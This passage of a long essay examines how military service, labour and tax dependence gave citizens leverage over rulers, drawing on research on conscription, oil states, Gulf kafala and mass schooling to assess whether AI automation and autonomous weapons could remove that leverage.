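If people's leverage depends on their military skill, a smaller army would not necessarily end it. The commenter who stresses skill imagines that middle-class engineers who fly drones could become the new heavy infantry, if wars still depend on them rather than on a few companies with powerful AI. The engineers would also lose that position if the drones flew themselves.

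### Why soldiers might hold out for the vote

*War and Endogenous Democracy* (Ticchi and Vindigni, 2008) explains why a government that needs willing soldiers may not be able to motivate them by promising money. One conscript who hangs back in battle is unlikely to change the result, so he needs a personal reason to risk his life. In the model, he fights hard if he expects the elite to share its income with him after the war, because he could lose his share if officers caught him shirking. But once the war is over, the elite would like to keep the money. It will honour its promise only if another war is likely, because soldiers who feel cheated will not fight hard next time.

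The reasoning resembles Acemoglu and Robinson's account of revolt, except that here the elite fears a foreign enemy. Ticchi and Vindigni assume that the risk of a new war is high just after the last one and falls if peace lasts.

In an invented example, an elite earns 100 a year and values next year's income at 90 per cent of this year's. The chance of another war is 50 per cent in the year after a war and 5 per cent a year once peace has settled. Soldiers will fight hard only if the elite permanently gives up 20 a year, the same amount the soldiers would take in taxes if they had the vote. If the elite gives up 20 a year, its income stream is worth 800. The table compares this with what the elite can expect if it breaks its promise, keeps the full 100 and loses the next war.

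| Share of income lost for good in a defeat | Value of keeping the promise | Value of breaking it just after the war | Value of breaking it in settled peace | What the elite does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 800 | 947 | 972 | Concedes nothing |
| 50% | 800 | 735 | 860 | Grants the vote |
| 80% | 800 | 575 | 777 | Pays soldiers but keeps power |

In the middle row, the elite would keep paying just after the war but stop once peace had settled. Soldiers can foresee this, so they will fight for a promise of the vote but not for a promise of money. The elite has to grant the vote only once, while it still fears another war. When defeat would cost 80 per cent, the elite fears war enough to keep paying even in settled peace, so it does not need to share power. When defeat would cost only 10 per cent, the elite would lose less by being defeated than by making either concession.

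Ticchi and Vindigni therefore expect democracy to emerge when the foreign threat is moderate. They use the model to explain why Prussia, and later Germany, rewarded its soldiers mainly with social and economic reforms. The model applies only to countries that fight with mass armies. A ruler who relied on a small professional force, or on machines, would have no reason to promise democracy or reforms.

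The model also leaves out other ways of getting people to fight. Marginal Revolution's *Nation-building, nationalism, and wars* (2017) reprints the abstract of a theory paper by the economists Alberto Alesina, Bryony Reich and Alessandro Riboni, who argue that elites who needed mass armies provided more public goods and took less for themselves, but also tried to make the population more uniform and more attached to the nation. Conscripts who were taught at school to love their country may ask for less in return for defending it.

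### How railways made mass armies possible

Political scientists have often dated the mass army to the French Revolution, which introduced the idea of a nation in arms. Onorato and his co-authors argue that the railway mattered more. An army on foot had to find most of its food along the way, so an army of millions would have starved. Trains could carry the men and their supplies.

Onorato and colleagues tested this on 443 observations, each covering one great power in one year of war, and compared each country with itself over time. They found no significant increase in army size after 1789. After 1859, when France made the first large military use of railways, armies were on average about two million men larger, and the share of the population under arms was 2.1 percentage points higher. After 1970, roughly when modern cruise missiles arrived, that share fell by 2 percentage points. Each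 additional thousand kilometres of railway was associated with 32,000 to 44,000 more soldiers, depending on which other factors they controlled for.

The evidence for the rise of mass armies is better than the evidence for their decline. Governments that expected war did not generally build more railway track, so it is less likely that they built railways because they planned large armies. But great powers have fought few wars since 1970, and nuclear weapons could explain the decline about as well as cruise missiles do. The results also depend a good deal on the two world wars.

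If this account is right, rulers needed millions of soldiers for only about a century, because of the technology of the time, so any leverage people gained from mass armies was temporary. Onorato and colleagues also found that democracies mobilised about 1.3 percentage points more of their population. The vote may therefore have made people more willing to serve, as well as being a reward for their service.

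### Conscription, war and the vote

*The Martial Origins of Democracy* (Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues, 2018) directly tests whether conscription widens the vote. It covers all countries and years since 1817 with available data in which some men still could not vote. The 1,371 observations include 47 extensions of the vote to poorer men. The paper estimates the chance of an extension in a given year, allowing for income, growth, urbanisation, rural inequality and dependence on oil or minerals.

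| Situation | Estimated chance of an extension in a year |
|---|---|
| No conscription, at peace or at war | About 1.5% |
| Conscription, at peace | 2.3% |
| Conscription, at war | 11.9% |

The difference between the first two rows is not statistically significant. Governments that conscripted young men in peacetime were hardly more likely to give them the vote than governments that did not conscript them, but governments that sent conscripts to war were several times more likely to. The result held when Ingesson and colleagues compared each country only with itself over time. But there were only 47 extensions of the vote in all, so the figure for conscripts sent to war must rest on a small number of wars.

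Two kinds of bargaining could produce this pattern. Governments may grant the vote in exchange for sacrifice, or because they fear millions of armed men who have learned to act together. Ingesson and colleagues reasoned that this fear would be greatest just after a war, when the soldiers come home, and would lead to reforms that went beyond a wider vote. They found no sign that conscription made a country more likely to become a democracy, even just after a war. This favours the exchange explanation, as does their finding of no link between conscription and votes for women, whom states did not conscript in large numbers.

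In Germany, a wider vote fell short of democracy. Ingesson and colleagues count Germany as a success for their theory, because Bismarck gave the vote to all men over 25 when he unified the country in 1871, after a war that conscripts had fought. Ticchi and Vindigni count it as a country that did not democratise. Both descriptions are fair, because German men elected a parliament but it could not dismiss the chancellor, who answered to the emperor.

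Ticchi and Vindigni also point out that many European countries introduced universal suffrage during or just after a world war. Their list includes Denmark, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden, which all stayed neutral in the First World War, so their governments were not repaying men for fighting in it. Sweden's parties agreed on reform in late 1918, just after a revolution in Germany. This fits Aidt and Jensen's finding that governments tended to extend the vote after revolutions abroad. Because war and the fear of revolution coincided in 1918, we can't separate their effects from the dates alone.

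### Taxes on the rich

Governments can also compensate soldiers through the tax system. The political scientists Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage argue in *Taxing the Rich* (2016) that governments raised taxes on the rich steeply during the world wars to compensate for the burden on those who fought. The state was conscripting poor men while factory owners profited from war contracts, so people demanded that it "conscript" wealth too. Scheve and Stasavage compare twenty countries over two centuries and find that those that mobilised mass armies raised their top tax rates far more than those that did not, and that democracy on its own had much less effect on these rates.

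In the United States, the top rate of income tax rose from 7 per cent in 1915 to 77 per cent in 1918. The need to fund the war does not by itself explain why the rich paid so much more, because the government could have raised the money from everyone.

American veterans received more direct rewards too. Ingesson and colleagues note that the country's first large public pension system served Civil War veterans and their families, and that the G.I. Bill later supported veterans of the Second World War. Both programmes helped people who had already fought, though neglecting them might have made it harder for the government to recruit for later wars.

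### Soldiers who gained little

Imperial Russia introduced universal conscription in 1874 but did not hold elections to a national parliament until 1906. The government granted these elections after losing a war against Japan and facing a revolution at home. Military need had earlier helped Russian peasants gain a basic legal freedom, though not the vote. After defeat in the Crimean War, reformers argued that Russia could not build a modern army with trained reserves while most peasants were serfs. This was one of several reasons the tsar ended serfdom in 1861.

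The Soviet Union called up roughly 34 million people during the Second World War and gave them no political choice. Decorated soldiers did receive monthly payments and free travel, but the government cancelled both from 1948. Ticchi and Vindigni's model predicts such broken promises, but it also implies that soldiers who expect them will not fight hard. Soviet soldiers fought anyway, partly because the German invaders were murdering civilians and partly because their own side punished retreat.

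A ruler can also choose soldiers who have little power to make demands. The historian Harold James observed in Project Syndicate in 2023 that Vladimir Putin had relied on mercenaries, prisoners and men from outlying regions to fight in Ukraine, while largely sparing Moscow and St Petersburg. Russia needs many soldiers, but their families live far from the capital and have little chance of acting together.

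Britain and France gave political rights to few people in the colonies that supplied their troops in the First World War. More than a million Indians served. Britain promised India gradual self-government in 1917, but the reform of 1919 gave the vote to only a small minority. In Senegal, Blaise Diagne, who represented four coastal towns in the French parliament, secured a law in 1916 that confirmed the towns' inhabitants as French citizens in return for military service. The men of these towns could already vote and had Diagne to bargain for them. Most other West African soldiers served without becoming citizens, and in 1944 French troops at Thiaroye, near Dakar, killed at least 35 West African soldiers who were demanding back pay.

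Black Americans won rights after military service and then lost them. About 180,000 Black men fought for the Union in the Civil War, and in 1870 a constitutional amendment barred states from denying anyone the vote because of race. After federal troops stopped protecting Black voters in the South in 1877, white politicians and armed groups gradually drove them from the polls with violence, poll taxes and literacy tests. By then the federal government no longer urgently needed Black soldiers and had lost interest in enforcing Black Americans' voting rights.

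Service in the First World War did not bring those rights back. According to NYU Law, the army began to recruit Black soldiers actively only midway through the Second World War, when it was very short of men. In 1948, President Truman ordered an end to segregation in the armed forces, but most Black Southerners could not vote safely until after the Voting Rights Act of 1965. By then, many Black families had moved to northern cities, where their votes could decide elections, and a protest movement had made southern violence a national embarrassment. Military service strengthened Black Americans' claim to political rights, but they still needed other leverage to enforce it.

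### Voters who had not served

New Zealand was not at war and had no women in its army when it gave women the vote in 1893. Campaigners had collected nearly 32,000 signatures, and politicians were considering how women would vote. This fits the finding in *Conquered or Granted?* that politicians extended the vote to women largely for electoral reasons.

Swiss men had voted nationally since 1848 and served in a citizen militia, and opponents of women's suffrage used that service as an argument for excluding women from politics. Men rejected votes for women in a referendum in 1959 and accepted them in another in 1971. Switzerland fought no war and did not begin conscripting women between the two referendums, so the link between military service and voting cannot explain why women won the vote, though it may help explain why they waited so long.

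Ticchi and Vindigni suggest that women earned the vote by working in factories and other civilian jobs during total wars. Ingesson and colleagues likewise see women's war work as the main reason Britain included them in its 1918 reform. But the only women who gained the vote under that reform were those over 30 who met a property qualification, which left out many of the younger women who had made shells. These limits fit better with a government that wanted to recognise women without letting them outnumber male voters. The exchange of votes for service was clearer in Canada, where a 1917 law gave the vote to everyone serving in the armed forces, including nurses, at a time when conscription was unpopular.

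These cases suggest that military service helps people gain rights when they can refuse to serve, or when politicians want their votes too. They also show that people can gain rights without serving. Soldiers may have first opened the political system to men, but this is doubtful in New Zealand because its settlers had inherited British institutions and most men there gained the vote without a mass war.

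### What happened after conscription ended

If the need for soldiers keeps people's rights in place, rights should have weakened where that need declined. Britain called up its last conscripts in 1960 and the United States ended its draft in 1973. France, Spain and Italy followed between 2001 and 2005, and Germany in 2011.

No rich democracy has taken the vote away from men after it stopped drafting them. During the Vietnam War, young Americans argued that anyone old enough to fight was old enough to vote, and in 1971 a constitutional amendment lowered the voting age from 21 to 18. Military service probably helped them win the vote, but they kept it when the draft ended in 1973. Britain lowered its voting age to 18 in 1969, nine years after its last call-up, so young Britons won the vote without serving.

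Welfare did not shrink either. Public social spending in rich countries rose from around 15 per cent of national income in 1980 to about 20 per cent by the late 2010s, according to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. Much of the increase went to pensions and health care for ageing populations, which military need can hardly explain.

Taxes on the rich did fall, as Scheve and Stasavage's theory predicts. The top American rate dropped from 70 per cent in 1981 to 28 per cent in 1988, and Britain cut its top rate on earnings from 83 per cent to 60 per cent in 1979 and to 40 per cent in 1988. But Britain had kept very high rates for almost two decades after conscription ended, and the United States had already cut its top rate from 91 per cent to 70 per cent in the mid-1960s, while it was still drafting men. Slow growth, inflation and competition for investment are other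 possible explanations. The end of the mass army may have weakened one argument for taxing the rich, making it easier for politicians to cut their taxes for these other reasons.

Comparisons between countries also give little support to the idea that conscription protects rights. Hungary ended conscription in 2004, and its government weakened the courts and the press after 2010. Sweden ended conscription in 2010 without a similar decline. Russia and Turkey kept it while their rulers removed most checks on their own power. Ingesson and colleagues found no link between conscription and the survival of democracy in their longer historical data. Nor did they find that conscription prevented coups, which is a separate question from whether conscripts will fire on a crowd. Argentina had conscripts for most of the twentieth century, and its officers still overthrew elected governments in 1930, 1955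 and 1976.

However, countries mostly ended conscription when they were rich, secure and allied to the United States, conditions that also made their democracies safer. They could restore it, as some European governments have begun to do, so their citizens kept some military value. They also still needed people to work and pay taxes. The end of conscription therefore tests what happens when one source of leverage weakens while the others remain.

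### How long rights outlast the need for soldiers

Half a century may be too short for a loss of protection to show. Harold James compares ordinary citizens today with the medieval aristocracy, which claimed power because it fought and, in his telling, lost its legitimacy once it retired to court. He fears the same will happen to ordinary people now that machines are taking over war. But the nobles held their privileges long after kings stopped relying on armoured knights. French nobles kept important tax exemptions until 1789, and the British House of Lords could block most laws until 1911. Nobles also owned much of the land and held many of the highest offices, so they had other ways to defend themselves, and people without property would probably lose their protection sooner.

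Rome is a better example for Ferejohn and Rosenbluth. According to their publisher's summary, they argue in part that democracy fell apart quickly when elites no longer needed citizens for defence. Roman citizens filled the legions and elected their magistrates for centuries. From the late second century BC, generals increasingly recruited poor volunteers who looked to their commander for land when they retired. Those armies fought the civil wars that ended the Republic, and in AD 14 the emperor Tiberius moved the election of magistrates from the people to the Senate. The change took more than a century, and many other quarrels contributed to it.

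Rome's professional soldiers gained much of the leverage that ordinary citizens lost. The emperor Augustus set up a treasury to pay them when they retired, and later armies made and removed emperors. The civilians of the capital no longer chose their rulers, but around 200,000 of them continued to receive free grain. Emperors wanted to be popular in the city and to avoid riots there. Residents of the provinces, who could not threaten the palace, were not entitled to free grain, and their taxes supplied part of the capital's grain.

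## What happens when a state can live without its citizens' work?

Roman emperors could give free grain to people who did little for them because taxpayers in the provinces grew it. A government with enough oil is in a similar position today, because a small workforce can pump the oil, foreigners pay for it, and the ruler needs little from the rest of the population. Researchers have studied such governments since about 1970, and their work is the closest we have to a test of how rulers behave when they don't need their citizens' labour.

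Drago and Laine rely heavily on this comparison in *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays from 2025. Their argument has four steps:

1. AI comes to do almost every job more cheaply than people can.
2. Companies and states then earn their money from AI, and very little from people's work.
3. Spending on people's education, health and wages therefore stops paying for itself.
4. Companies and states cut that spending, and most people can no longer support themselves.

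Drago and Laine assume step 1. They expect people to keep some manual jobs until robots improve, but they focus mainly on what happens afterwards.

Drago and Laine argue for step 2 by comparing AI with oil. Both need enormous investment, so a few companies and states are likely to control them, and governments would tax those companies instead of workers. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5 per cent of the average rich country's revenue in 2022, whereas oil supplies about 30 per cent of Norway's and 75 per cent of Saudi Arabia's. They suggest watching for a shift towards the oil states' figures. But this step also assumes that AI will be very profitable to own. If many companies sold equally good AI, competition would push its price down towards its running costs. Customers would get most of the benefit, leaving less profit for governments to tax.

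Step 3 mostly follows from steps 1 and 2. Drago and Laine argue that a state with no use for educated workers would have no financial reason to fund schools, however much parents wanted them. This is their reply to the common objection that parents will always want human teachers.

Step 4 needs a further premise. Drago and Laine say the powerful look after people because people bring in money and because people can help remove them from power. Steps 1 to 3 remove only the first reason. Drago and Laine argue that in autocracies, AI surveillance and armed drones would remove the second. Democracies would still have elections, so for them the argument depends on competition between states. A government that taxed its AI companies to support everyone might fall behind one that let them reinvest that money.

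For this last point, Drago and Laine's *The Intelligence Curse* draws on *Anarchy as Architect*, a 2024 paper by MacInnes and colleagues, who argue that states can keep only social arrangements that survive rivalry with other states. For example, bronze was scarce, so bronze weapons favoured a small elite in chariots. Iron could equip whole armies of ordinary men, and inequality fell. The example supports the claim that technology can change who holds power, but it gives little guidance on how much welfare a rich state can afford. Drago and Laine concede that cultures and institutions can resist incentives, so the outcome isn't certain. They expect incentives to outweigh both in the long run, and their best-studied evidence is the oil states.

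### What oil did to democracy

Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, used data on 113 states from 1971 to 1997 to test whether rentier states, whose governments receive money directly from oil or minerals, are less democratic. He compared each country's oil exports, as a share of its economy, with its score on a ten-point democracy scale five years later. He controlled for income, religion, membership of the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) and the country's earlier democracy score.

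A state that relied on oil as much as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait lost about 1.5 points. Oil had a larger effect in poor countries. In Ross's model, an oil field producing $10 billion a year lowers the score of a country of twenty million people by 0.93 points if its average income is $800, but by only 0.16 points if it is $8,000.

Exports of food and other farm goods had no such effect. Farming employs many people and usually leaves less money for the state, so this fits the idea that a ruler's dependence on people's work protects democracy. Mining employs few people, and in this study mineral exports harmed democracy as much as oil did. But later research has not consistently found this effect for minerals other than oil, so a small workforce can't be the whole explanation.

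Ross also tested how oil might do this. Governments with oil money can tax people less, which may give people less reason to demand a say. These governments can also buy off opponents and spend more on their armed forces. When Ross added the share of revenue that came from personal, corporate and sales taxes to his model, the estimated effect of oil shrank by 17 per cent. Adding government spending reduced it by 7 per cent, and adding military spending reduced it by 6 per cent. The tests are crude, but they leave most of the effect unexplained. Ross quotes the Middle East specialist John Waterbury, who thought that heavy taxes in the region had provoked revolts without leading people to demand democracy.

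A bigger problem, which Ross reported in a footnote, was that the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant when he compared each country only with itself over time. Oil states differ from others in many ways, including their colonial history, and any of these differences might explain why they are less democratic.

Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, tried to deal with this by collecting data back to 1800 and following countries over time. They looked at 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals. As resource income rose, democracy tended to decline in eight of them and improve in 19, with no clear pattern in the other 26. When they combined the data for 163 countries, they found no sign that oil harmed democracy in the long run.

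Andersen and Ross (2014) replied in *The Big Oil Change*, using the same data. They pointed out that most of the two centuries contain little information about oil, because only four countries produced significant amounts as late as 1949. Until the 1970s, a handful of Western companies also kept much of the profit. Governments then nationalised the industry or renegotiated their contracts, and by one estimate their share of oil profits rose from 50 per cent in the early 1960s to 98 per cent by 1974.

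Between 1940 and 1980, oil producers became democracies at almost exactly the same rate as other countries. After 1980, countries without significant oil became democracies more than twice as often as oil producers. Andersen and Ross also objected to comparing oil states only with their own past. Many oil states became somewhat more democratic after the 1970s, but countries without oil made much larger gains, so the oil states may have missed most of a worldwide shift toward democracy.

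The result held for every turning point from 1982 to 1990 that Andersen and Ross tried, which makes it less likely that they mistook chance for a pattern by picking a turning point after looking at the data. Lall (2017) reached the same conclusion using a better method to fill gaps in the data. But the effect is fairly small. An extra $2,600 or so of oil income per person lowers a country's score by one to five points out of 100 over five years, depending on the turning point.

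By his 2013 review, *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, Ross had narrowed his claim. The evidence was strongest that oil helps existing autocracies survive, and no country with high oil and gas income had successfully become a democracy since 1960. It was unclear whether oil also weakens democracies, partly because few democracies have much of it.

Even the narrower claim may depend heavily on one region. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, argue that any resource curse is largely confined to the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. Oil producers in Latin America, including Mexico, became democratic, and so did Indonesia. Smith and Waldner also think the small Gulf monarchies distort the figures, because they are not a fair sample of the small principalities that once existed. After correcting for this, Smith and Waldner find no general curse. The evidence therefore supports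 the claim that oil money tends to help some autocrats stay in power, but gives much less support to the claim that it does so in every state that receives it.

If Andersen and Ross are right about the 1970s, oil strengthened autocrats only once they, rather than foreign companies, collected most of the profit. AI profits now go mainly to companies. A ruler who nationalised those companies or taxed them heavily could stop depending on everyone else's taxes, but taxing them is also the most obvious way to support people who have lost their wages.

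### Did oil states stop investing in people?

Step 4 of the intelligence curse is about spending on people, which studies of democracy do not measure. Smith (2013), in *The Resource Curse Exorcised*, studied major resource discoveries since 1950 in countries that had not been resource-rich. He found that incomes and education levels rose and fewer infants died, while democratic institutions got weaker. *The Long-Run Effects of Oil Wealth on Development* used differences in geology, which politics cannot influence, to estimate the effect of oil, and also found higher incomes and less democracy.

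So on average, oil gave people more material protection and less political protection. That counts against step 4, at least for oil. Drago and Laine could answer that oil states still needed people to run their ministries, fill their armies and prepare for the day the oil ran out. AI might remove all of these needs, which is why they expect its effects to be stronger.

Countries also vary enormously around the average. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both countries were desperately poor around 1970, each had a single autocrat for decades, and both later earned a little over $8,000 a year per person from natural resources. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109 per thousand, and a small group around the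 president took most of the money.

Eibl and Hertog attribute generous welfare mainly to the threat of revolt. Oman's sultan came to power in 1970, during a rebellion in the southern province of Dhofar, and he spent money on the population as well as fighting the rebels. His subjects' work was worth little to him compared with oil, but they could still have helped to overthrow him. This supports the claim that leverage brings protection, and suggests that the threat of revolt can be enough even when a ruler doesn't need people's work.

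Drago and Laine doubt that such welfare is secure, because a ruler who no longer feels threatened can return to repression. Acemoglu and Robinson distrust an elite's promises for much the same reason. Oman's welfare has outlasted the rebellion by half a century, though later rulers could hardly be sure that there would never be another.

### Why Norway is different

Norway found large oil reserves in 1969 and is now one of the richest and most democratic countries in the world. Its government invests the oil money in a fund worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per inhabitant. The Norwegian economist Steinar Holden points out that Norway had been a stable democracy since 1905, with honest officials, working courts and a critical press. Politicians who wanted to take the oil money for themselves would have had to overcome all of these safeguards.

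Other studies suggest that Norway was not just lucky. *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy* (Masi and Ricciuti, 2019) compared 12 countries that had oil shocks with weighted averages of similar countries that did not. Most became less democratic in the long run, but those that were already highly democratic did not. *Resource Windfalls, Political Regimes, and Political Stability* (Caselli and Tesei, 2011) found that windfalls had no effect on the political system of democracies.

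Guyana, a poorer and more fragile democracy, began pumping oil in 2019. Swenson and Schmoll conclude in *Ballots over Barrels* that oil has not fundamentally changed the country's politics in the way the theory of the resource curse predicts. But Guyana has produced oil for only a few years, and studies by Andersen and Ross suggest that oil's political effects build up slowly.

These findings give citizens of today's democracies some reason for hope, because their institutions would be in place before full automation arrived. But Norway still needs its people. Most of them have jobs, the state gets around 70 per cent of its revenue from sources other than oil, and unions can stop much of the economy, including the oil platforms. Norway shows that a democracy can cope with a large income that few people work to produce, but no democracy has yet stopped needing its citizens' work altogether.

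### Citizens and foreign workers in the Gulf

The Gulf monarchies come closer to that condition. Many of their citizens' jobs are government posts that exist largely to share out oil money. In Kuwait, roughly four in five employed citizens work for the state. Foreigners build the roads, staff the shops and care for the children. The workforce figures in the table are approximate and refer to the early 2020s.

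| Country | Foreigners' share of the workforce | Citizens' say in national government |
|---|---|---|
| Qatar | About 95% | The emir appoints an advisory council; a 2024 referendum ended partial elections to it |
| United Arab Emirates | About 90% | Voters whom the rulers select choose half of an advisory council |
| Kuwait | About 80% | The emir dissolved the elected parliament in 2024 and suspended parts of the constitution |
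| Saudi Arabia | About 75% | The king appoints an advisory council |
| Oman | About 75% | Citizens elect one chamber, which has limited powers; parties are illegal |

Citizens of these countries generally receive free schooling and health care, and many get cheap fuel and help with housing. They pay no income tax on their salaries. When uprisings spread through the Arab world in 2011, Saudi Arabia announced about $130 billion of new spending, including housing and 60,000 jobs in the interior ministry. Kuwait gave every citizen 1,000 dinars, then worth about $3,500, and more than a year of free basic foods. Qatar raised the pay of civilian state employees by 60 per cent. These rulers evidently still worried about what their citizens might do.

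In *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) support their proposal to tax the use of AI models by claiming that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman. The World Bank classes both as high-income countries, and both are in the top category of the United Nations' Human Development Index, which combines income, schooling and life expectancy. Average income could mislead if a few princes had most of the money, but a country's child mortality could not fall to 9 per thousand if most of its citizens lived in abject poverty. There is real poverty in Saudi Arabia, some of which Philip Alston, then the UN's expert on extreme poverty, reported seeing on a visit in 2017, but it does not affect most citizens.

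The claim is much closer to the truth for Venezuela, where a large university survey in 2021 classed more than nine in ten people as poor by income. But Venezuelans became this poor after oil revenue collapsed under a government that had mismanaged the oil industry and the wider economy. For much of the twentieth century, when oil money was plentiful, Venezuela was one of the richest countries in Latin America, and it was a democracy for several decades.

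Gulf citizens have little say over their benefits, which rulers can take away. When oil prices fell in 2020, Saudi Arabia tripled its sales tax to 15 per cent and stopped a monthly allowance for state employees, without a vote by elected representatives. Since 2024, Kuwait has stripped tens of thousands of people of their citizenship, many of them women who had become Kuwaiti by marriage. People who lose their citizenship can also lose a state job, a pension and subsidised housing.

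Saudi women gained some rights when the government, which planned to depend less on oil, wanted them to work. It ended its ban on women driving in 2018. The share of Saudi women in the labour force roughly doubled within a few years. Drago and Laine reasonably treat this as a sign that rulers are more generous to people they need. But just weeks before the ban ended, the police arrested several of the women who had campaigned against it. The government evidently wanted women to work but didn't want to encourage anyone to think that protest had won them the right to drive.

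Foreign workers are indispensable but have much weaker protection than citizens. Under the sponsorship system known as *kafala*, a worker's right to stay depends on one employer. Until 2018 most foreign workers in Qatar needed their employer's permission to leave the country, and until 2020 they needed it to change jobs. Qatar's minimum wage, introduced in 2021, is 1,000 riyals (about $275) a month, plus food and housing. In Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, foreign workers cannot form unions and risk deportation if they strike.

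Gulf citizens therefore live well even though their work matters little, while the migrants who do the essential work live badly. A Nepali builder in Doha has value in the sense described earlier but hardly any leverage, because his employer can send him home and hire one of the many others who want the job. Citizens have some leverage because they are hard to deport and could support a rival prince or a revolt. There are also few enough of them that the state can easily afford to keep them content. Qatar has perhaps 350,000 citizens and some of the largest gas reserves in the world. An AI company's home government might find it just as easy to support a small population, but it could hardly do the same for the rest of the world.

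Foreign workers have done better when their home government could withhold their labour. In 2018, after a Filipina maid was found murdered in her employers' freezer, the Philippines stopped sending new workers to Kuwait. Within months, Kuwait signed an agreement letting workers keep their passports and phones. The Philippine government had to answer to the workers' families, and it could cut off the supply of new workers, which no single maid could do. If machines replaced the maids, the government would lose that leverage.

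### Schools that taught obedience

Drago and Laine say that states provide good schools, among other things, because productive citizens bring in more tax. The political scientist Agustina Paglayan has found that many governments had other reasons for providing them. Her study *The Non-Democratic Roots of Mass Education* (2021) covered 109 countries over 200 years. On average, state-controlled primary schooling began almost a century before democracy. In about three-quarters of the countries that became democracies, most children already had access to primary school, so democracy had little effect on enrolment.

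The needs of industry do not easily explain the schooling that came before democracy. Prussia was largely agricultural when Frederick the Great made schooling compulsory in 1763, and England, which industrialised first, did not make attendance compulsory everywhere until 1880. Paglayan argues in a later book, *Raised to Obey* (2024), that rulers often wanted schools to make the poor more obedient, especially after an uprising had frightened them.

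Her study of Chile supports this. After a civil war in 1859, the government expanded primary schooling in the provinces that had rebelled. Paglayan finds that officials hoped to teach respect for authority rather than to please those provinces. She also finds that primary schooling tended to expand after civil wars elsewhere in Latin America and in Europe.

This weakens the claim that states educate people because they need workers, and suggests that some schooling could survive full automation. A ruler who still feared the population might keep schools open to teach loyalty. But such schooling might do little to protect citizens, because a school can teach children not to object while teaching them to read. A ruler with automated surveillance might also decide that it secures obedience at a lower cost than schools do.

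Paglayan's evidence mostly concerns primary schools. Governments later paid for a large expansion of secondary schools, technical colleges and universities, when employers wanted more skilled workers and voters wanted better prospects for their children. Drago and Laine's explanation probably fits that expansion better, so automation may threaten advanced education more than basic schooling.

### How much governments still depend on workers

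*Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution*, a forum post, suggests judging citizens' leverage partly by how much a state relies on widely shared work and taxation. By that standard, governments still depend heavily on workers. The International Labour Organization estimated that workers received about 52 per cent of the world's income in 2024, only 1.6 percentage points less than in 2004. By late 2025, workers' share in American businesses was the lowest since records began in 1947, but it was still more than half.

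Governments in rich countries also depend on their citizens' work for much of their revenue. Personal income taxes and social security contributions each bring in around a quarter of government revenue, and most of that money comes from wages. Much of the revenue from sales taxes does too, since people spend what they earn. In the United States, income and payroll taxes on individuals provide more than four-fifths of federal revenue.

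Irwin and colleagues use a formula by the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood to show how this could change. The most that a government can raise by taxing work, as a share of the whole economy, is

(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α)).

Here α (alpha) is the share of income that goes to owners of capital, 1 − α is the share that goes to workers, and ε (epsilon) measures how much taxable work people give up when taxes rise. Suppose ε is 0.5. If workers receive 60 per cent of income, taxes on work can raise at most 46 per cent of national income, which is more than most rich countries collect from all taxes. If workers receive only 10 per cent, those taxes can raise at most 9.5 per cent, and the government must find most of its money elsewhere.

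However, labour's share of income is an imperfect guide to workers' leverage, because a few workers in vital jobs can have a great deal while many other essential workers have little. During what economic historians call Engels' pause, between about 1790 and 1830, output per worker in Britain rose quickly while real wages stagnated. Factory workers had little bargaining power even though the factories could not run without them.

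AI has so far had only a limited effect on employment. In August 2026, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen published an update to their research on American payroll records, with a title that begins "No Widespread Displacement". But they found that employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. Such a gap can open if firms hire fewer beginners, even without dismissing anyone. It may also have other causes, such as higher interest rates or earlier over-hiring in software. If AI is the main cause, young people are losing their route into skilled work, but employers still need most of the people who already do it.

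David Autor, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has argued in talks that the labour market sustains democracy. He gave part of the reasoning in *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?* (2015). Market economies distribute income mainly by paying for scarce labour, and nearly everyone has some labour to sell. If labour were no longer scarce, wealth would be plentiful, but people would need another claim to a share of it.

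A wage can also give people some independence. A nurse at a private hospital can campaign against the government and still expect her salary, whereas a Kuwaiti whose job, house and citizenship depend on the state has more to lose by speaking out. But wages alone don't make people free. British mill workers earned wages for decades before they could vote, and construction workers in Doha earn wages today but have few political rights.

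## What changes when force no longer depends on soldiers and police who can refuse?

Oil money frees a ruler from depending on most people's work, but he still needs people to use force for him. If enough of them defect, he can lose power within days. The philosopher David Hume wrote in 1741 that a sultan might drive his subjects like animals but had to lead his own guards "like men, by their opinion". A ruler with an army of obedient machines would not need even the guards' good opinion.

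### Why refusal spreads

An order to clear a square goes from the ruler to a general, then through colonels and captains to a few hundred soldiers with rifles. Anyone along the way can stop it, often without open mutiny. A general can ask for the order in writing, a captain can take the wrong road, and soldiers can fire over the crowd's heads.

A soldier who obeys may face a trial or revenge if the government falls, and one who refuses may face prison or execution if it survives. Suppose, with invented numbers, that he counts revenge as a loss of 10 and prison as a loss of 30, and thinks the government will fall with probability q. His expected loss is 10q if he obeys and 30(1 − q) if he refuses, so he refuses only if q is above 0.75. If he also hates the idea of shooting unarmed people as much as a loss of 12, his expected loss from obeying rises to 10q + 12, and he refuses once q passes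 0.45.

His estimate of q depends largely on what he expects other soldiers to do, because each refusal makes the government more likely to fall. The sociologist Mark Granovetter described such chain reactions in 1978, using riots as his example. In a company of 100 soldiers, one man might refuse whatever happens, another if one man already has, another if two have, and so on. All 100 would end up refusing. But if the man who was waiting for one refusal waits for two instead, only the first man refuses, and the officers arrest him. The two companies are almost identical, so even the soldiers could hardly predict which would mutiny.

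Machines could therefore prevent refusal without replacing every soldier. The reluctant soldier refuses if he estimates q at 0.5. If the government then acquires enough autonomous weapons to lower q to 0.3, he obeys, even though he dislikes the order as much as before.

### The danger of a strong army

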